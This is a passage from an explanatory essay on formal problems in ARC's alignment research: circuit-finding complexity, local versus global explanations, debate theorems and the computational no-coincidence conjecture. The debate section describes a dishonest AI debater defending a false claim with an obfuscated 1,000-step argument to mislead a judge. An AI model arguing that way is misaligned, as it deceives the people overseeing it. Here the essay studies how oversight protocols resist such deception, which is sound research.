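Hadad and colleagues also show how much longer it can take to find circuits with an exact guarantee. They used verification software to find circuits whose output stays close to the network's on every input within a small distance of chosen images. On small photographs, a search that tested only sampled inputs took about a quarter of a second and found circuits with an average of 16 components, but only 46.5% of them had this property. The verified search took about 50 minutes and found circuits with an average of 19 components, all of which had the property.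 On another dataset, only 9.5% of the circuits found by sampling had it. The guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but only in small regions around the chosen images, and the networks were far smaller than modern language models.

They also proved that removing components one at a time avoids the trap in the example if adding components to a working circuit can never break it. The method then ends with a circuit from which we can't remove any group of components without breaking it. In the example, adding a component can break a working circuit, because v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together don't.

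### Why explaining every input can be easier

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) found that when an explanation is a set of input features, it is easier to find one for all inputs than for a single input. For circuits, explanations of all inputs are harder to find, as we might expect. In the paper, an explanation of a single input is the smallest set of features whose values are enough to fix the output, whatever the other features are. An explanation of all inputs is the smallest set that is enough in every case.

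The small network from the beginning reads 100 bits and outputs 1 only when the first two are both 1. When both are 0, either one alone explains the output, because it guarantees a 0. An explanation that works for every input needs both bits and no others.

Bassan and colleagues proved that there is always just one minimal set for all inputs, whereas a single input can have exponentially many. We can therefore find the global set by trying to drop each feature once, which takes 100 checks in this example. Each check can still be hard, because it has to rule out every counterexample. Here is how the two kinds of explanation compare for multilayer perceptrons:

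| Smallest explanation | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Set of input features | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

coNP is the class of problems for which every "no" answer has a short certificate, such as a counterexample. Testing a circuit on one input takes a single run, but testing a set of features on one input requires considering every way of filling in the remaining features. There may also be exponentially many sets to test.

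So we can't conclude that explaining a network completely is harder or easier than explaining one answer. The result depends on what we count as an explanation, and we can't derive that choice from a theorem. A set of features is also a very incomplete explanation. For example, a network that outputs 1 when at least one of its first two input bits is 1 has the same global set as the network above, although the two compute different functions.

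These hardness results don't refute ARC's plan, because they concern the worst possible finished network, while ARC wants to build its explanation by following training and doesn't need it to be as small as possible. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they think the evidence so far is against this.

### What two debaters can prove to a judge

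Debate also has an exact version. *AI safety via debate* (2018) treats the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and assumes that the debaters play perfectly. It shows that such debates can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. With a certificate from a single adviser, the judge could settle only questions in NP, which researchers believe is a much smaller class.

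Suppose two debaters disagree about whether White can force a win within 50 moves in a game like chess. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 10¹⁴⁸ ways the game could go, far too many for the judge to examine. But if the debater who says White can force a win plays White and the other plays Black, the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see who wins. If White does have a forced win, the debater playing White can win against any defence.

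But a debater might have to search exponentially many possibilities to play perfectly. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates about the result of a long computation that may consult human judgement. If the computation takes a polynomial number of steps, the honest debater can win with polynomial effort, even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power.

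Debaters with limited computing power also face the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false claim with a 1,000-step argument that works only if every step is true. One step is false, but neither debater knows which. If the judge can check only one step, the honest debater has to guess, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake.

The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to reduce this problem. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability. The prover then disputes one of the probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the probability that all are true is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator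 can therefore doubt the conclusion without knowing which step is false.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computation as its opponent. Roughly, small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion much. The argument with 1,000 steps doesn't qualify, because raising each probability from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the chance that all the steps are true from 37% to 90%. An honest prover would need a more stable argument, and some true claims may not have one.

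These theorems concern one question at a time, so even a perfect debate can leave out anything nobody asks about. They also define the right answer through the judge's own procedure, so they can't show that a debate recovers everything a network has learned. A debate that can solve PSPACE problems therefore isn't necessarily universal in Christiano's sense.

### Coincidences that need a reason

ARC's exact problem starts from an informal principle. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that whenever an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. David Matolcsi describes ARC's stronger version, in which every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation in the right formal language that is not much longer than the statement itself. He calls this the cornerstone of ARC's agenda.

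The reason doesn't have to be a proof. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but a simple argument persuades most mathematicians. A number n near a million has about a 1 in 14 chance of being prime, and the chance changes with the size of n. If we treat the chances for n and n + 2 as independent, we should expect about 6,250 pairs of twin primes below a million. They are not quite independent, since n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Correcting for such dependencies raises the estimate to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169. The same calculation predicts that the number of pairs grows without limit.

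Deciding which coincidences are outrageous is harder. Hilton hopes to judge this by the complexity of a statement instead of by mathematical taste. With 10 bits we can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each would happen 1% of the time by chance, we should expect about ten of them to happen. The principle applies only when such coincidences happen much more often than chance would predict, so it doesn't imply a reason for these ten.

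Matolcsi finds the principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible. He and his colleagues looked at many famous theorems and almost always found a heuristic explanation that seemed no more complex than the statement. The Hadamard conjecture, which worried him most, states that for every multiple of four, there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions.

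A simple count shows why this conjecture is a difficult case. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to fill a 20 × 20 table with 1s and −1s. Two random rows agree in exactly ten positions with probability about 0.176, and there are 190 pairs of rows. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of suitable tables would be 2⁴⁰⁰ × 0.176¹⁹⁰, or about 10⁻²³. Yet mathematicians can construct such tables at this size and many others. Most expect that one exists for every multiple of four, but nobody has found a simple reason why. Matolcsi concludes that ARC is more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everybody has missed. He considers this an awkward belief on which to build an alignment agenda.

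He also doubts that ARC can create the formal language. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but nobody has given them anything like the formal language that proofs have. He thinks doing so would be a revolutionary achievement and that ARC has not got very far towards it, and he reports that ARC has given this work a low priority. Without the language, nobody can measure the length of an explanation, so the principle is also an open theory problem. For instance, Matolcsi and his colleagues could not settle whether the simplest explanation of Jacobi's four-square theorem, which counts the ways to write a number as a sum of four squares, is as simple as the theorem.

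### Random reversible circuits

ARC made the principle exact for one kind of coincidence. A reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros has an output that also ends in n zeros. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads C and a string π and either accepts or rejects, such that:

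- for every C that has the property P(C), there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists

If n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of finding none would be around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, and it shrinks further as n grows.

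Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips its last bit and leaves the others alone, any input ending in 0 gives an output ending in 1, and π can contain this observation. V couldn't check the property by sampling inputs instead. If n = 100, only about one eligible input in 10³⁰ would be a counterexample in a typical random circuit, so a sample would almost certainly contain none, whether or not the circuit has the property.

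The conjecture does not require designing a language for explanations, because V can be any polynomial-time algorithm and an explanation is whatever V accepts. It also allows V to be wrong about a small fraction of random circuits, so heuristic explanations might suffice. If V never accepted a circuit without the property, π would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers think is false.

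Refuting the conjecture may be extremely difficult. If NP equals coNP, then a V that never makes mistakes exists, and the conjecture is true as long as random circuits rarely have the property, as researchers expect. Given that assumption, disproving the conjecture would also prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ. A more realistic refutation would rely on some other unproved assumption, such as one from cryptography.

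Obfuscation alone would not refute the conjecture. If someone disguises a circuit that has the property for a simple reason, π could contain the original circuit and the random choices used to disguise it. V could then repeat the process and check that it produces the disguised circuit. Such a π exists even if only the circuit's designer could find it, which is enough for the conjecture but not for ARC's larger plan.

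A later paper, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, proves that with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, in which V makes mistakes on a much smaller fraction of circuits. There is a limit to how little running time the extra accuracy can require. If V's running time grew slowly enough as the permitted fraction shrank, V could avoid mistakes altogether, because the number of circuits of a given size is finite. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP again, and one of the researchers behind it thought it unlikely that anybody could show this easily.

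Even a proof of the conjecture would leave out most of what a universal explanation should contain. V only accepts or rejects, and it checks a circuit for only one property. A π that makes V accept need not contain information about anything else the circuit computes.

### Moving to an exact problem

The two main definitions are less precise than these problems, but they try to cover much more:

| Problem | What is still undefined | What a solution could leave out |
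|---|---|---|
| Ascription universality | "Reasonable" ascriptions, "nice" properties and the judge's beliefs | Only beliefs that no reasonable procedure ascribes to the network |
| Matching sampling principle | "Mechanistic" | Beliefs that nobody can turn into a numerical question |
| Beating sampling on wide random networks | Nothing | Everything that training adds |
| Smallest circuit | Nothing | Whatever the network computes but doesn't need for its output |
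| Debate with perfect play | Nothing | Whatever nobody asks about |
| No-coincidence conjecture | Nothing | Every other property, and how to find π |

People can work on an exactly stated problem without sharing the intuitions behind it. The contestants in ARC's estimation challenge, for instance, didn't have to agree on what understanding is. Researchers can also use tools built for other problems. Finding a small circuit for one input is NP-complete, so they can translate it into a standard logic problem and use existing programs that often work well in practice.

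A solution to a formally specified problem may be correct but uninformative. Before choosing reversible circuits, ARC's researchers tried a version of the no-coincidence principle about triangles in random graphs. Suppose a graph has three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is connected with a probability of 1%. It will contain about a million triangles on average, so a very different number would call for an explanation. The principle turned out to be true in this setting, but for a reason the researchers considered fairly uninteresting, because the setting wasn't rich enough. They concluded that they needed a different problem, and they could judge this only by going back to their intuitions about explanation.

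Failure in an exact special case can also be stronger evidence against a general principle than success is for it. ARC's success on wide random networks is only modest evidence for the matching sampling principle, but if no mechanistic method could match sampling even on random networks, the principle would be false. Nobody could prove such a failure yet, because the proof would need a definition of "mechanistic". Hilbert and Ackermann's question had the same difficulty before Turing.

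ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough for the principle to guide its research. That may be enough while its researchers are looking for methods that work, since they can judge each one as they find it. But outsiders would have to rely on ARC's judgement to know whether a new method counts as mechanistic.
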